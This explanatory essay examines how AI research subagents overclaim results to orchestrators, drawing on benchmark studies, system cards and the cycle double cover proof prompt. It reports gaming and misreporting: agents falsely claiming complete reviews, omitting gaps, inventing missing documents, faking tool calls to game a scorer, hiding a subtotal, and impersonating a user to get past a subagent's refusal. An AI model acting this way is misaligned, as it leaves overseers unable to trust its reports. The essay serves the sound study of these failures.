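# Keeping AI research subagents from overclaiming results to their orchestrators

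## How a research orchestrator depends on its subagents' reports

In automated mathematics and science, an orchestrator is an AI agent that divides a problem into parts, assigns them to other AI agents, called subagents, and combines their reports. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop. It runs code or searches files, reads the result and chooses its next step. People have used such teams to work on competition mathematics, software and, in 2026, some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

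An orchestrator gets most of its information about the work from its subagents' reports. These reports sometimes contain incorrect proofs, claim work the subagents did not do, or overstate how close a partial result is to the goal. If the orchestrator relies on such a report, it plans its next round of work around results it does not have.

### Why the work is split, and what comes back

Speed is one reason to split the work. Subagents can run at the same time, so a set of independent tasks takes only as long as the slowest one. In research, where nobody knows which approach will succeed, a team can try many at once.

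The other reason is that the orchestrator's memory is limited. Everything a language model takes into account at once, including its instructions, earlier messages and tool output, has to fit into a context window. The window's size is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. The window also has a hard limit. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage on Anthropic's research system in which the lead agent saves its plan to an outside memory, because the plan would be cut off if the context exceeded 200,000 tokens.

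A subagent gets around this by starting with a fresh context window. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's manual for its agent-building kit, the orchestrator passes only the text of the assignment, so a subagent ordinarily sees none of the orchestrator's earlier conversation. The orchestrator gets back only the subagent's final message, which is the report. It does not receive the transcript, the full record of the subagent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic estimates that a subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000, so the orchestrator sees perhaps a twentieth of the work, and often much less.

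Some designers hide even more from the orchestrator. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system for translating research mathematics into a computer-checkable language. One of its agents writes informal proofs and revises them through rounds of criticism that the orchestrator doesn't see, so that the orchestrator's context is saved for strategy. Subagents write all of the mathematics.

During an ordinary run, an orchestrator bases its decisions on its subagents' reports, because reading every transcript in full would fill its context window with the material it delegated work to avoid. The transcripts are usually still on disk, so someone can go back to them.

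### One claim on its way to a paper

In *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP*, Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to prove twelve problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in Rocq, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. One orchestrator launched 141 subagents. The researchers counted 55 that worked on single lemmas (smaller statements proved on the way to a theorem), 36 that repaired errors and 15 that did verification. The human prompt was only two sentences long, and the orchestrator wrote the multi-paragraph proof strategies in the subagents' assignments. The agents solved ten of the twelve problems.

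A claim in such a system starts as an assignment, such as proving a lemma. A subagent attempts it, perhaps for hours, and writes a report. The orchestrator accepts the report, maybe after another agent has looked it over, and enters the lemma in its notes or in a store that all the agents share. Other subagents then receive the lemma as an established fact, and the agent or person who writes the final paper includes it.

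In an invented example of how that goes wrong, an orchestrator is trying to prove an old conjecture, that every positive even number is the difference of two primes. It asks subagent A to prove Lemma 1, that n² + n + 41 is prime for every integer n ≥ 0. A checks n = 0 to n = 39, finds a prime all forty times, and reports "Lemma 1 proved". The lemma is false, because n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

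Subagent B now receives Lemma 1 as a fact. B subtracts the value at n from the value at n + 1:

(n + 1)² + (n + 1) + 41 − (n² + n + 41) = 2n + 2.

As n runs through 0, 1, 2 and so on, 2n + 2 runs through every positive even number, and by Lemma 1 both values are prime, so the theorem follows. Subagent C deduces from the theorem that for every positive whole number k, some number has a prime exactly k below it and another exactly k above it. This deduction is also correct, given what C had to work with.

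A checker who goes over B's algebra or C's deduction will correctly pass both. Each result depends on Lemma 1 being true, but the paper leaves out that condition. Testing the theorem on actual numbers doesn't reveal the problem either. The proof first fails at 80, where it gives the pair 1,681 and 1,601, because 1,681 is 41². But 80 is also 83 − 3, so a sceptic who tests it will still find two primes. The conjecture may well be true, but the paper doesn't prove it.

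Long proofs make this worse. If a result depends on 100 accepted lemmas, each with an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real errors are not independent, and mathematicians can often repair a false lemma, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why a small error rate per report may not be good enough.

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) observed something similar in finance. They chained four agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer) and altered 346 figures just after the first stage. In their illustration, a company's costs of $63.1 billion become $71.2 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% rise from the false figure, the writer attributes it to supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the text as well-structured. A separate auditor model, without access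 to the true figures, flagged 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's text but only 50.9% in the last agent's. No agent was trying to mislead anyone. However, the agents ran on small, older models, and the reviewer was deliberately given no source documents. The drop in detection may also be milder in mathematics, because a lemma can pass between agents word for word, while the prose around a figure changes. The problem in the invented example was that nobody had a reason to recheck Lemma 1.

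Errors follow much the same route in failed runs of real systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 such runs and finds a median of five recorded hops between where an error entered and where it became visible. Commonly, an agent formed a false belief and sent it to another agent, and the belief then led to an action. When agents also reread one another's text round after round, a false claim can spread between peers. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines a "false consensus" as one in which adoption of a false claim across the group passes a set threshold and stays above it for several rounds. An orchestrator that polls its subagents at that point will get matching answers that all come from one source.

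Better record-keeping helps with part of this. *Danus* (2026), which presents a system for research mathematics, warns that badly handled shared memory can spread erroneous intermediate results. The system keeps its agents' findings in a "fact graph". According to *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), it adds a claim to the graph, along with the claim's proof and logical dependencies, once a verifier has approved it. If Lemma 1 were in such a graph and somebody found the counterexample, the links would show that B's and C's results depend on the lemma. But somebody would still have to find the counterexample, and the facts in the graph have been verified only informally.

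The orchestrator's report to a human has the same weakness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes a review of the card's draft by another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5. According to the review, internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5, when it orchestrates other agents, can pass their claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable" and plans to analyse multi-agent settings in future.

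### What can be wrong with a report

An overclaim is a report that asserts work or a result that the agent's own record does not support. Subagent A's "Lemma 1 proved" is an overclaim because A's transcript contains forty computed values and no proof. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a slightly narrower definition, in which evidence in the agent's own context must contradict what it asserts, as when it claims to have read a file it never opened. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, also count claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond the record. This wider definition is more useful for research, where the usual fault is reporting a probable result as proved. In one of Yang and He's cases, from a real conversation with a developer, an agent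 added code to create missing database tables and announced that the tables would now exist. The agent had made the edit, but it had no grounds for announcing the effect, because the code discarded every command it was supposed to run.

In an omission, the agent neither discloses a gap in its work nor denies it. One of Smyth and colleagues' test tasks is to vet a collection of mathematical proofs before sign-off. An agent that opened thirty of forty files, listed the errors it found and didn't mention the other ten would have said nothing false, but most readers would assume those ten were fine. Smyth and colleagues therefore class both omissions and overclaims as "misleading", in contrast to admissions, in which the agent discloses that it did not cover everything. In their tests, misleading reports of incomplete work far outnumbered admissions.

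A false proof is an argument that an agent presents as a proof but that doesn't establish the statement. Before the Putnam run, Baudart and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attempt 244 theorems in Rocq, and 20 of the resulting files compiled without errors but contained false proofs. Fourteen used "Admitted", a command that makes Rocq accept a statement without proof. The other six avoided proving the original theorem by redefining a type, which in effect changed the theorem's meaning. The researchers built a stricter verification tool in response.

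Inflated progress is a partial result presented as closer to the goal than it is. Suppose subagent D tries to prove the even-number theorem without Lemma 1 and reports that the proof is complete "up to one technical lemma", namely that for every k some number has a prime exactly k below it and another exactly k above it. Two such primes are 2k apart, and any two primes 2k apart have such a number halfway between them, so the missing lemma just restates the theorem. D has said nothing false about the logic, but the team is no closer to a proof.

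A false proof can result from misreporting or from honest error, which is a separate problem. If A had written out a full argument with a subtle mistake and reported it unchanged, the report would have matched the transcript, but the lemma would still have been false. Someone would have to check the mathematics to find the mistake, because comparing the report with the transcript would not reveal it. A subagent can also report a correct theorem but give a false account of how many cases it tested.

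Deception requires intent. Experiments on strategic deception typically give a model a goal to protect or a misdeed to conceal. Smyth and colleagues did neither, and their definition does not require inferring what the agent meant. That seems right for this purpose, because the orchestrator is misinformed whether or not the agent meant to deceive it. It is also far easier to establish from a transcript whether an agent opened a file than why it wrote that it had. Intent would matter if an agent were also willing to falsify the transcript.

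### The problem at scale

In the largest run with a published account, OpenAI's agents settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid motion can break down from a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company divided its agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave the versions of the problem that would count as a proof and those that would count as a disproof to separate groups. Staff later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group and fed these into new prompts, so people and software shared the orchestrator's job. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It reached its result about 88 hours after the first agents started, and checking the result by machine in the proof language Lean took another 17 hours.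 The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced some 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 tokens per message. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. No person could have read all the output, since the messages alone would take one reader more than three years of full-time work at ten seconds each, and the complete output would take more than seven centuries of nonstop reading.

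Researchers have proposed or built five kinds of safeguards against overclaiming. Developers can instruct and train subagents to report honestly, including any gaps in their work. They can send each claim to other agents assigned only to find fault with it. In mathematics, the orchestrator can accept only results that come with a computer-checked formal proof. Human experts can referee the work, as they do for journals. For experimental results, which have no proof to check, an auditor can compare the report with the transcript, code and data behind it.

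## How often agents misreport their own work

The most direct evidence of how often agents misreport their work comes from OverclaimBench, a test suite in which Smyth and colleagues gave agents long but feasible reviews and compared each final report with the transcript. In about two thirds of the runs, the agent left part of the material unread, and in four out of five of those runs, it didn't say so in its report.

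### Reviews that stop short

OverclaimBench has five tasks. In the one closest to research, an agent checks 240 proofs and judges whether a mathematical appendix is ready for sign-off. The others are a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of an infrastructure configuration (100 files), a decision on releasing a payments service (221 files) and a planning brief drawn from a software team's backlog (519 files). The researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files, including three incorrect steps among the proofs.

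They ran eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line programs and four open-weight models in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, for a total of 1,140 runs. The largest set of files, the proofs, fills 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so lack of room doesn't explain why those models skipped files. The prompts also asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, so an honest agent had an obvious place to mention any files it had skipped.

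The researchers used a generous rule for what counts as reading a file. They counted a file as touched if a single line found only in that file appeared in the output of any tool that the agent or its subagents used, so an agent that saw only the first line of a long proof could get credit for reading all of it. For runs that still left files untouched, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the final report with the list of untouched files and classed the report as an overclaim, an omission or an admission. When the researchers had it judge every such run eight times, it gave the same label all eight times in 91% of cases, and most of the inconsistency was between overclaim and omission.

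Even under this rule, 774 runs (67.9%) were incomplete. Of the reports on those runs, 409 (52.8%) falsely claimed a complete review, 213 (27.5%) didn't mention the gap, and 152 (19.6%) admitted it. The first two groups were misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews and about 55% of all reports. The misleading share of reports on incomplete reviews ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 misled mostly by omission, with 54 omissions and 8 overclaims, while Opus 5 misled only by overclaiming, in 36 reports, and admitted the gap in the other 25.

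In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 files, reported reading all 240 in full and found none of the planted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 21 and wrote that it had "cross-checked" all 240 against the minutes of a seminar. This counts as an omission because "cross-checked" doesn't quite assert reading. Opus 5, in one of its better runs, found two of the three errors. It reported that it had read 74 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread ones in a particular folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". An orchestrator could act on that report by sending another agent to the unread folder.

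Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Most of this difference probably comes from how much the agents read, since agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the evidence for them and hardly any when they hadn't. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, perhaps because many admissions came from the proof review, where the errors are hard to spot. So an honest report is no sign of a thorough review, but its reader will at least know that the review was incomplete.

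An agent can also open a file without checking it. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off, in some runs it certified the proof after restating the flawed step in its correct, standard form. In those runs it also reported that every step had a justification, although the flawed step was the only one in the file without any. Smyth and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking what was on the page. For a mathematical orchestrator this is arguably worse than a skipped file, because anyone who checks the transcript will see that the agent did read the proof.

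These percentages don't carry over to other work. There were only five tasks, none of which required an agent to prove anything new, and the researchers made them large and complicated because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the test harder for Anthropic's models. The omission figure depends on what readers assume, since someone who asks for a one-page brief may not expect the agent to open every file. The figure for explicit overclaims, 52.8%, doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is safer to quote.

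### When subagents do the reading

Smyth and colleagues ran a separate experiment on orchestrators, which report on other agents' work as well as their own. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models did the same five tasks, with instructions either to use subagents for substantive portions of the review or to do everything alone. The researchers ran each combination of model, task and instruction 20 times, for a total of 1,200 runs.

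Delegation made the reviews better. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. Far fewer reviews were incomplete, but when one was, the final report was usually less candid about it:

| Model | Incomplete reviews out of 100 (alone → with subagents) | Misleading share of those (alone → with subagents) |
|---|---|---|
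| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 → 57 | 60.8% → 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 → 6 | 75.0% → 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 → 22 | 64.9% → 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 → 22 | 95.1% → 90.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 → 64 | 93.3% → 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 → 24 | 95.7% → 100% |
| All six (out of 600) | 342 → 195 | 80.7% → 93.8% |

Agents with subagents produced fewer misleading reports overall, 183 in 600 runs compared with 276 in 600 for agents working alone, because fewer of their reviews had a gap to hide. But when a review was incomplete, they disclosed the gap less often, in 12 of 195 cases compared with 66 of 342. The two groups of incomplete reviews aren't quite comparable, since delegation may have completed exactly the reviews whose gaps an agent would have noticed and admitted. The Opus 5 figure of 83.3% represents five of six reports.

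The experiment scores only the orchestrator's final report, so it does not show what the subagents told the orchestrator. A misleading summary could arise in at least two ways. A subagent may read thirty files but claim to have read forty, and the orchestrator repeats the claim in good faith. Or the subagent may disclose the ten unread files, and the orchestrator drops the caveat when it merges the reports. Checking subagents' reports would address the first problem, but the second requires a way to keep caveats in the summary. Under the study's definition, the first case isn't an overclaim by the orchestrator, because the evidence against the claim is only in the subagent's context.

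Yang and colleagues found a real case that resembles the second. An application was playing no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving any. In the final report, this possibility became a definite claim that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated the component as the cause.

Orchestrators can also report delegated work clearly. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Fable 5 listed which parts of an infrastructure configuration it had read itself and which it had given to a subagent, and said it had independently verified the subagent's major findings. The transcript confirmed that, between them, Fable 5 and the subagent had read every line of the 100 files.

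### Misreports in ordinary use, and when tools break

Counting files catches only one kind of claim. Yang and colleagues took a wider view by studying real conversations between developers and coding agents, from logs the developers had agreed to share. They started with claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then conceded were wrong or unsupported, and sorted 339 of these by type.

Overstated success accounts for 235 of the claims (69.3%). In 110 cases the agent said something was complete or correct when a required part was missing or wrong, and in 71 it promised behaviour that failed under a condition the promise covered. In 56 the agent treated a real but limited result as proof of a larger one. For example, an agent tested a software plug-in against a mock client and assured the user it should start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. This last type is closest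 to subagent A's forty primes in the invented example.

The other categories are smaller, and a few claims fall into more than one. Agents misreported observations in 45 claims. One agent filtered a code checker's output down to lines containing the word "Checked" and then announced "All clean", though the one line left didn't show that. In 28 claims, the agent used real evidence about the wrong thing, such as a health check that described an older version of the software. The last category is faulty technical explanations, with 42 claims.

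In many of these cases the agent had done real work, which makes its claims harder to catch than outright fabrications. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes to the wrong repository and reported "Done". Checking the tests would not have revealed the mistake.

Complaints can't show how common the problem is, so the researchers also annotated 435 reports from randomly sampled sessions. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%), and three or more in 57. Nobody designed this work to provoke misreporting, so in that respect the figure is better evidence of ordinary behavior than the higher ones from OverclaimBench. It may be an underestimate for the sampled reports, because the researchers counted no error when they couldn't settle a claim. The developers were early adopters working in public repositories, so the rate may differ for other users.

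Agents also misreport when an obstacle prevents them from doing the task. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 200 small tasks with a broken tool, an irrelevant file or a document that didn't exist. When the file-reading tool was broken, the agents didn't mention it in 62.5% of tasks on average, from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When the researchers asked for a nonexistent document, the agents made up a local copy in 45% of tasks without any hint that it was synthetic. In some logs, a search returns nothing ("Dose found: None") just before the agent reports a specific value.

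Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are old, but a follow-up test on three of them is still useful to anyone designing an orchestrator. Many of the tasks required a fixed answer format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one model, from 95% to 72.5% for another and from 87.5% to 52.5% for the third. Some of what they call deception probably occurred because the format gave the model no way to report a problem, such as a file it couldn't open. Explicitly telling the same three models not to guess and to report anomalies also helped, cutting the rates from 64–83% to 25–50%.

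### Why developers' own figures are so much lower

Anthropic reports a far lower rate in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. A classifier screens the company's training episodes for "lying about its own work", meaning a final report that contradicts what the model did. It flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 on the same set of training environments.

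Much of the gap comes from what each group counts. Anthropic built its classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, and its rate is a share of all episodes, however short or easy. OverclaimBench's 80.4% covers only unfinished reviews and includes omissions. Explicit overclaims occurred in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs, which is still about 200 times Anthropic's rate, so the length and tedium of the tasks presumably explain a good deal of the rest. The downward trend across Anthropic's models is informative, but the rate itself is a poor guide to how an agent behaves late in a long task, such as on its two-hundredth proof.

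Anthropic had models summarise about 1.5 million training episodes for Claude Opus 5. The clearest concerning pattern was that the model gave confident final answers that its private reasoning could not support, sometimes describing checks that appear nowhere in that reasoning. Most of these cases involved mathematics. In one, the model was given a cube-folding puzzle, privately settled on B because that seemed the typical answer, and then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges. Anthropic does not report how often this pattern occurred.

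There is less evidence about orchestrators. Anthropic's Opus 5 card warns that the model can relay subagents' claims unverified, but does not include the measurements behind this warning. In the September card, Anthropic still describes its automated audit's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as relatively thin. That card does record rare cases of misreporting in the opposite direction, from orchestrator to subagent. When a subagent refused to post a code review without the user's own instruction, Fable 5.1 tried to start a new subagent with a message in the user's name, which falsely stated that the user had written the review. A safety check blocked the command.

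OverclaimBench did not include Fable 5.1 or OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6-sol. That is encouraging, though the figure isn't specific to overclaiming.

### Why agents overclaim

None of these studies varied how a model was trained, so the evidence for any cause is indirect.

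One explanation is that training rewards apparent success. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever scored well. If a report that admits a gap scores lower than one that claims completeness, the model learns not to admit gaps. The incentive to overclaim grows with the task, because reading 240 proofs takes far more work than reading five, while claiming to have read them all takes no more. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI gave this sort of explanation for its earlier model o3, blaming the model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments, which learned to insert assurances of success into its output and got higher scores from the judge without becoming more accurate.

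If this explanation is right, misreports should tend to overstate success, and 69.3% of the claims that Yang and He's team sorted do. This evidence is weaker than it looks because users have little reason to complain about an agent that undersells its work. Some misreports also have no obvious benefit for the agent. One agent in the same study reported fourteen items on a to-do list that had ten. When Opus 5 scored how likely some code was to compile, it repeatedly settled on 0.85 in its reasoning but then answered 0.82. Rewards for apparent success probably explain many overclaims, but some misreports look like simple mistakes.

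A related explanation is that graders can't see enough of the work. A grader that reads only the final answer can't tell a finished review from one that is only described well. An orchestrator is in the same position, so a reporting style that satisfies such a grader will tend to satisfy the orchestrator too. Giving the grader the transcript may not be enough. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both the report and the transcript and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It caught 59.7% of them. When the same model went through the report claim by claim, guided by their list of error types, it caught 87.0%. A grader with the full record and a casual instruction would therefore still miss many unfaithful claims. If it gives one score for the whole run, a false sentence in an otherwise good run earns the same reward as the work.

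Agents might also start tampering with their transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

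Models may also overclaim because their training tasks were short enough that they always finished them. "I checked every file" would then always have been true in training, so a model would not have learned to say it only after checking every file. It would keep making the claim on longer tasks, even when it was false. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. This explanation fits the finding that simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce overclaims, but so does the explanation based on rewards.

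Models trained on impossible tasks offer a partial test of whether agents overclaim because their training lacked such examples. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to be less deceptive, reported every time that a document did not exist. Yet it failed to mention a broken file reader in 62.5% of tasks and a missing download tool in 72.5%. The later GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. The training seems to have helped with only a narrow range of failures, so a lack of examples may not be the whole problem.

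In some transcripts, the model also plainly noticed the mismatch. Anthropic describes one in which Opus 5 calculated 3,300 for a multiple-choice question that didn't offer that answer. It guessed at the answer key, chose 3,600, and decided to leave out a subtotal that would have made the choice look inconsistent. A model that had never learned to tell claiming from doing would have had no reason to hide the subtotal. Anthropic saw misleading answers this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, so the case shows that a model can mislead knowingly, but not that it usually does.

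Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that the false claims don't come from agents losing track of what they have read. If they did, they should cluster among nearly finished reviews, where a few missed files are easy to overlook. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no better at avoiding such claims.

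Losing track is much more plausible for an orchestrator, which doesn't see its subagents' tool calls. If the subagents miss five files out of 221 and don't mention it, the orchestrator can't tell from their reports. In a file review, a program could catch the gap by comparing the files the orchestrator assigned with the ones its subagents opened.

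## The case for honesty by instruction and training

When a subagent skips a file or leaves a lemma unproved, the evidence of the gap is usually in its context as it writes its report, so it could disclose the gap in one sentence. Anyone who looks for the gap later has to reread the transcript or redo the mathematics. The easiest way to prevent overclaims is therefore to tell subagents how to report and train them to do it.

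Reporting rules take up a page or two of the assignment. They apply to every kind of claim, including ones that no proof checker can handle, such as how many files an agent read or whether an experiment worked. They also reduce the work of other safeguards, because a checker who knows that step 7 is unproved can go straight there. The rules help even if they don't always work. If they halve the number of false reports, every later check has half as many to catch.

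An effect of about that size is plausible. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report anomalies, the rate of unreported failures fell by very roughly half. But Smyth and colleagues asked every agent in OverclaimBench to describe the scope of its review, and most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### OpenAI's instructions to 64 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open for about fifty years. The company also released the instructions it had given the model, titled *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*. These instructions are the best-known attempt to control subagents' reports by instruction.

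A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A cycle is a loop that returns to its starting point without repeating an edge or passing through a point twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two, so no cycle can contain it. The conjecture is that every graph without bridges has a list of cycles in which each edge appears exactly twice. For a triangle, the list is the triangle itself, repeated twice.

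The prompt begins with definitions, including cases that a mathematician might think too trivial to mention. For example, it specifies that two edges between the same vertices form a cycle of length two, and that a graph with no edges has an empty cover. OpenAI then lists results that don't count as a solution, including proofs for special classes of graphs, computer checks up to a fixed size, and reductions to another unproved conjecture. Baudart and colleagues' agents had sometimes "proved" a theorem by changing what it meant. Under a prompt this exact, an agent that solves an easier problem and reports that it solved the real one is clearly violating its instructions.

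The next rules are meant to keep the agents' work independent. The main agent, which OpenAI calls the root agent, can run up to 64 agents at once. It has to start them on different approaches and avoid telling most of them which approach currently looks best, so that they don't all converge on the same attractive but incomplete argument. It also keeps a registry of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea rather than wording, so that it doesn't mistake twenty versions of one idea for twenty independent signs that the idea works.

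Subagents have to return "concrete lemmas, constructions, equations, or counterexamples to proposed sublemmas". The root agent must reject status reports, "vague optimism" and any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" is routine. That last rule addresses a risk specific to this problem. It is easy to make suitable choices around each vertex separately but hard to make them agree across the whole graph, so an agent could do the easy part and call the hard part routine.

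A concrete report can still be false. In the invented example about primes, subagent A's "Lemma 1 proved" would satisfy this rule because it names a precise lemma. But a single value of *n* refutes it, which can't happen with a claim as vague as "this approach looks promising". Another rule would apply to subagent D's claim to have finished "up to one technical lemma". If a route ends at a lemma as hard as the conjecture, the root agent must mark the route as blocked and assign more agents to it only when someone proposes a new mechanism.

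Finally, OpenAI requires some agents to attack every candidate proof, and lists the ways proofs of this conjecture tend to fail. One is to treat a closed route that repeats an edge as a cycle. Any connected graph has a closed route that follows every edge once in each direction. If that route counted as a cycle, the conjecture would be trivial, and it would hold even for graphs with bridges, where it is false. Another is to simplify the graph in a way that creates a bridge, which leaves the simplified graph with no cover to build on. The list also warns against circular arguments that assume an equivalent form of the conjecture. Writing such a list takes expertise, so this part of the prompt is harder to reuse on a new problem than the ban on vague optimism.

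### The proof and its checks

The proof in OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* is only about two pages long. *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* (Geelen, 2026) and *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (Oum, 2026) give rewritten versions that are easier to follow.

The first step reduces the problem to graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every vertex. The second gives each edge a three-bit label other than 000, so that the three labels at every vertex add up to 000 when added bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. François Jaeger had proved in the 1970s that every bridgeless graph has such a labelling.

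We now want to give each edge two colours, chosen from the eight possible strings of three bits, so that every colour appears an even number of times at every vertex. The edges of any one colour then split into cycles. Since every edge has two colours, it lies in exactly two of these cycles.

At a single vertex this is easy, because each edge can take the labels of the other two edges as its colours:

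| Label of the edge | Its two colours |
|---|---|
| 100 | 010 and 110 |
| 010 | 100 and 110 |
| 110 | 100 and 010 |

Every colour in the table appears twice. But the same recipe may give an edge a different pair of colours at its other end. We can try to fix this by adding the same string to all the colours at a vertex, which keeps the counts even. The question is whether we can choose a string for each vertex so that the two ends of every edge agree.

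This amounts to solving a system of linear equations in bits, which has a solution unless some of the equations add up to 0 = 1. The proof takes any combination of equations in which the unknowns cancel and works out what is left on the other side. The remainder counts certain edges twice, once at each end, so it is even and equals 0 modulo 2. The equations therefore never add up to 0 = 1, and the system has a solution. This is the global compatibility step that OpenAI had forbidden the agents to call routine.

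Mathematicians have checked the proof thoroughly. Carmesin, in *The cycle double cover theorem*, states that it is correct. Geelen and Oum finished their versions within a month of the announcement, and Oum assumes only two standard theorems without proof. Carmesin also mentions three computer-checked versions in Lean: one by Krystal Guo that covers the core argument, one that Carmesin wrote with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur, and one by OpenAI. The reference list of *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers* (2026) dates OpenAI's version to July 9, 2026. *Beyond the Library* describes a further Lean proof of the theorem, 5,713 lines long, which assumes three classical results, including the two Oum assumes.

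According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations. Instructions cover only what their author thought of, and the prompt contains no rule about crediting earlier work.

### Instructions that pull against each other

Parts of the prompt could encourage the overclaiming that the rest is meant to prevent. OpenAI tells the model to assume that a complete proof exists, and not to answer that the problem is open. These instructions are meant to make the model try, because mathematicians often find that models won't attempt a famous problem on the grounds that people have failed to solve it. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, describes most of the prompt as "scaffolding"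 to get real effort out of the model.

But an agent that assumes a proof exists also has a reason to expect that someone will eventually fill every gap. If the conjecture had been false, the only result the root agent was allowed to return would have been a false proof. OpenAI handled this better for the Navier–Stokes problem by assigning proof and disproof to separate groups of agents.

The prompt also gives conflicting instructions for what to do without a proof. The root agent is to report "only the strongest rigorously proved derivation and its exact remaining gap", but a few lines later it may return only when it has a complete proof, and must not return a partial result, an isolated missing lemma or a "best effort" summary. The second rule could be read as a ban on stopping early, and the first as advice for when something else cuts the run short, but OpenAI doesn't say so. An agent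 that gives priority to the second rule has no honest way to finish without a proof, so it can either keep going indefinitely or present something else as a proof.

Subagents face a milder version of the same problem. The root agent has to reject status reports such as "I tried this for an hour and found nothing," so a subagent without a result might send a trivial lemma or make a weak one sound important. In tests by Guo and colleagues, models concealed far fewer failures once they no longer had to answer in a fixed format. It would probably help to give subagents an accepted format for reporting failure, such as a list of their attempts and the exact step where each one failed.

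We can't tell how much the honesty clauses contributed, because OpenAI's document contains the prompt from one successful run and no ablation. An ablation would remove one group of clauses at a time and compare the resulting reports. Even if that run produced no false reports, the adversarial agents or a stronger model might be the reason.

The agents in this run also may not have followed every clause of the prompt. OpenAI told the model to spend at least eight hours on the problem before even thinking of returning, an instruction Scientific American had singled out as perhaps the most important part of the prompt. According to The Decoder, the run took just under an hour. Ignoring the rule was sensible if the model already had a proof, but it means that a rule's presence in a prompt is weak evidence of its effect.

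### Labels that a subagent cannot award itself

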